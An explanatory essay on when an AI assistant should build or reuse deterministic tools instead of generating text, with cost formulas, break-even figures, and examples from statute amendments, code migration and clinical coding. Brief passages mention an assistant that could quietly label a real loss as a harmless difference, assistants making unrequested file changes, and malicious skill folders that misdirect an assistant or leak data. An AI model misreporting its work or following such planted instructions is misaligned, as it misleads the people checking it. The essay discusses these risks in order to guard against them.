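| Tool built by engineers | €4.43 | €40,000 | about 6,600 items |
| Same tool written by an assistant | €4.43 | €1,000 | about 170 items |
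| Direct generation, 99% of errors caught | €1.50 | – | any volume |

Uncaught errors account for €10 of the €10.46, so improving the checks saves far more than using a cheaper model. If checks catch 99 percent of the model's errors, direct generation costs €1.50 and is cheaper than the tool at any volume. If they catch about 96 percent, the two methods cost the same per item, excluding the cost of building the tool.

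Applying the better checks to the tool too lowers its cost to €2.16 per item, nearly all of it for items done by hand. If the model handled those items instead, the combined cost would be only about €0.17 per item. A tool that an assistant wrote for €1,000 would then pay for itself after about 750 items, even compared with well-checked direct generation. This assumes that the items now done by hand are no harder for the model than the rest, which is optimistic.

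Trooskens and colleagues measured a break-even point on 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and its inputs. Writing a program for a task took 9,600 tokens, while having the model handle each request took 552, so the program used fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* describes the same advantage for rules about company founders, because once a model has written a rule as code, applying it to 100,000 people requires no more model use than applying it to 1,000.

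However, 17 requests is a lower limit, because it leaves out the work of describing the task and preparing test cases. That work is necessary, since all 400 programs ran without errors but 16 gave wrong results, which only a comparison with known answers revealed.

### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is errors that affect every item at once. Suppose an office has 10,000 items and the tool handles 9,300 of them. If the tool's 0.1 percent error rate comes from scattered errors, about nine items will be wrong, at an average total cost of roughly €23,000. The same rate could mean one chance in 1,000 that a bug damages all 9,300 items. The average cost is the same, but if the bug occurs and nobody catches it, the loss is €46.5 million. An office that couldn't survive such a loss shouldn't base its decision on the average cost.

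Checking a few outputs by hand before releasing any would reveal such a bug, so this check is worth far more than the formula implies. Releasing the items in batches limits the damage from a bug that the check misses. Direct generation needs the same precautions, because a badly worded prompt can make a model repeat one mistake throughout.

The formula also leaves out the cost of checking. If a reviewer paid €40 an hour spends three minutes on each item, the review adds €2, and well-checked direct generation costs €3.50 per item instead of €1.50. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes review in its full cost of delegation, along with providing context, specifying the task, doing it and recovering from failures. In one of its comparisons, a large model handed coding work to a smaller local model. The large model's bill rose from about $0.13 to $0.19, and the work took 126 seconds instead of 27.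 Handing work to a rule-based tool has similar overheads, and the tool will also need maintenance.

Most offices don't know p or d. Estimating p takes a large sample, and estimating d takes planted errors, as in the mammogram experiment. The loss is uncertain too, and much of it may fall on other people, such as someone who pays the wrong penalty. The publisher's accounts won't include that person's cost unless the publisher decides to count it.

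### An amendment, a migration and a clinical note

The table applies the six questions to three examples from earlier sections.

| Question | New penalty in section 12(2) | Bloomberg's C++ build files | Outpatient note with a displaced disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone state the rule in full? | Yes, after reading the amending act | Yes for one standardized group, partly for the others | Only the codebook and billing rules |
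| Does a tool cover the cases? | Yes, a replace command | Yes for 1,877 of about 6,700 repositories | It can find valid codes but not settle the diagnosis |
| How many cases are there? | One | About 6,700 | Thousands of notes a year |
| Must untouched text stay identical? | Yes | No, but the program must still work the same way | No, almost none of it survives |
| Will a check catch an error? | Outside the new figure, yes | Usually, by building and testing the program | Invalid codes yes, wrong valid codes often not |
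| What does an uncaught error cost? | People pay the wrong penalty | A program fails in use | A wrong bill and a misleading record |

For the amendment, the assistant should read the act, write down the edit, and have an existing program apply it. Building a new tool for one case makes no sense, but that doesn't justify regenerating the section.

The migration needs the rule-based generator for the standardized repositories and model-filled templates for the others. Corchero and colleagues estimate that converting a C++ repository by hand takes about two person-days, so converting all 6,700 would take about 60 person-years. But they concluded that a group of about 20 or fewer repositories doesn't justify its own automation. For small, unusual groups, they recommend a rough draft that the owners can finish.

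For the clinical note, the model should list the conditions it finds and quote the sentence that supports each one. A program can then look up the codes and apply the billing rules, and a human coder can settle the doubtful diagnoses. The volume of notes would easily justify building the program, but the human coder is still needed because many wrong codes are valid codes, which a validity check would not catch.

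Trooskens and colleagues give an example of this division in a related task, deciding whether an insurer will cover a GLP-1 drug, which treats diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, A1c (a measure of blood sugar), body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments failed. A fixed rule then approves the drug for patients who have diabetes, or who have a BMI of at least 30 and whose earlier treatments failed. If the A1c value is not between 3 and 20, the program sends the case to a person.

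The program would still approve the drug if the model wrongly recorded diabetes alongside a plausible A1c. But a reviewer can read the whole decision rule in a minute and notice discrepancies. For example, the written specification requires a BMI between 10 and 100, while the published program tests only the A1c. The extraction step, whose code the example doesn't show, may check the BMI, and the reviewer can ask whether it does.

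### What the assistant should do and report

These steps put the six questions into practice:

1. Confirm that every input arrived complete. If a file is missing or unreadable, stop and say so.
2. Look for an existing tool that covers the task. Run it on a copy, and have the program write the final file.
3. If no tool exists but the rule is clear and there are many cases, write one. Test it on examples with known answers, including some that it should reject.
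4. For a one-off change, propose a small edit and have a program apply it within limits fixed beforehand.
5. If the task requires rewriting whole passages, produce a draft, label it as one, and list every difference from the source. Don't put it into use until someone has reviewed it.

The programmer Armin Ronacher used the third step to convert a blog from one markup language to another (*Tools*, 2025). He feared a model would subtly change the wording if it converted the posts itself, so he had it write a conversion program based on syntax trees and a second program that compared the web pages before and after conversion. The model improved both programs on ten posts, then ran them on the whole blog. After about half an hour the result was acceptable, and Ronacher trusted it because he could review the method and spot-check the posts. He says that converting 150 posts this way took about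 as much effort as converting 15.

One weakness of this method is that the model also decided which differences the comparison should ignore. It could have listed a real loss as a harmless formatting difference, so a person should read that list first. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues that when a model writes code instead of results, any error is a programming error that someone can find and fix, but this is true only if someone checks the code.

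An improvised tool can also corrupt the file. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpacked a Word document, edited the XML inside and repacked it. The edit could look correct while other parts of the file still used the old names, so Word might reject the document or silently discard the edits. Before an assistant delivers a Word file, it should open the file in Word, or in a program that reads it the same way, and confirm that the change is there.

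*RevGuard* gives an example of limits fixed before an edit is made. A change to a paper's title may affect only one file and at most two lines, and three listed passages must survive exactly. The software saves only the version it has checked, and refuses if the file has changed since the check. In a stress test, the researchers planted faults in edits to LaTeX documents. Ordinary patches, which replace one exact passage, let in 132 faults in 180 attempts. Fixed limits let in none, whether one model wrote the limits or a second model also reviewed them. Git, the version-control program, combined 176 of 180 edits without a conflict but let in 123 faults, so a clean merge doesn't show that every change was authorized.

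Limits can also be too tight. In the main experiment, edits succeeded in 46 of 48 attempts under model-written limits and in 44 of 48 under the researchers' stricter limits. That difference is too small to mean much, but at least one failure came from a limit that blocked legitimate work. For a statute, an occasional needless refusal is acceptable. None of these limits can detect a wrong figure in the passage the assistant was allowed to change.

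The assistant's report should name the tool it used, the items it did not handle, the changes it made, and the checks it ran. An invented report on the penalty might read:

> I used the office's replace tool to change "£500" to "£750" in section 12(2), as section 4 of the amending act requires. A comparison with the 1 March text showed no other differences. I did not apply section 7, because it amends a schedule that is missing from the folder. Could you please check the new figure and supply the schedule?

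The report on a large batch should account for every item. If 1,000 items arrived and the tool changed 930, the report has to list the other 70 by name. The counts, list of changes and check results should come from the surrounding software's records, as with the log of opened files. The assistant can then explain why it left an item out.

If the same kind of task is likely to recur, the assistant should also save the tool and its tests. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes one way to do this, using a folder of instructions and scripts that an assistant can load when it needs them. One such folder includes a program that lists the fields of a PDF form, so the assistant doesn't have to write one each time. An office should review these folders as carefully as any other software, since Anthropic warns that a malicious one can misdirect an assistant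 or leak data.

### Will better models make tools obsolete?

The cost formula partly supports this objection. If the model in the invented example made one error in 100,000 items instead of one in 50, direct generation would cost about €0.11 per item, and any tool that left work for people would cost more.

Still, the office would need about 300,000 error-free samples to know that the error rate was so low. General progress in language models is a poor substitute for this testing, because models improve unevenly across fields. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a field if it kept at least 98 percent of the content after 20 edits. The best model they tested met that standard in only 11 of 52 fields.

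Newer systems do better at making the requested change than at leaving the rest alone. In September 2026, Wu and Wu reported on three commercial assistants, including OpenAI's Codex with a GPT-6 model. On 50 easy tasks with office files, Codex made every requested change, but only 42 files passed when the researchers also checked for unrequested changes. In the other eight, a hidden worksheet had become visible. That may be harmless in many spreadsheets, but it exposes private information if the sheet holds salaries.

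No assistant fully passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which required consistent changes across a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. The files may still have been of some use, since average scores were between 44 and 51 out of 100, and some of the checks may have rejected acceptable wording. But the result gives little reason to think that tools and checks are no longer needed.

Better models also make tools cheaper to build. In the invented example, having an assistant write the tool lowered the break-even point from about 6,600 items to 170. A more capable model is also more likely to use a tool correctly, unlike the small models that got worse when given a calculator. Even a model that never made a mistake would take longer and cost more than a tool to sort a list or copy a statute.

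Tools that make up for a model's poor reading are the most likely to become obsolete, like the import analysis at Bloomberg, which had taken weeks to write. With each new model, Corchero and colleagues reviewed their deterministic preparation steps. When the model could do a step itself, they kept the code only if it made the pipeline more reproducible or easier to debug, but they kept verification deterministic throughout.

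### Should a model ever write high-stakes text?

Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* describes an Excel function that puts a language model's answer directly into a cell. It tells users to use ordinary formulas for any calculation that must be accurate or reproducible, and to avoid AI-generated output for financial reporting, legal documents and other high-stakes uses. It also warns that a cell's answer may change over time even if the inputs stay the same.

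This is good advice for that function, which used a small model from 2025 and gives the user an answer but no rule to inspect. The advice doesn't rule out asking a model to write a `SUM` formula, which a user can read and test before relying on it.

A complete ban would also cover work that rules can't do, such as reading an oddly worded amendment or deciding what a doctor meant. People would have to do that work, and they make mistakes too. The invented example assumed they made none. If they got 1 percent of items wrong and checks caught half of those errors, each item would cost about €55 instead of €30. A model with good checks could then be cheaper and safer than a person without them.

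The best argument for a ban is that it is easy to follow, whereas the cost formula needs an error rate and a detection rate that few offices have measured. Until an office has measured them, it can reasonably forbid using unreviewed model text wherever an error could do serious harm. The model can still read the source, propose edits and write tools, and the office can measure the model's error rate by comparing its proposals with the editors' final versions.
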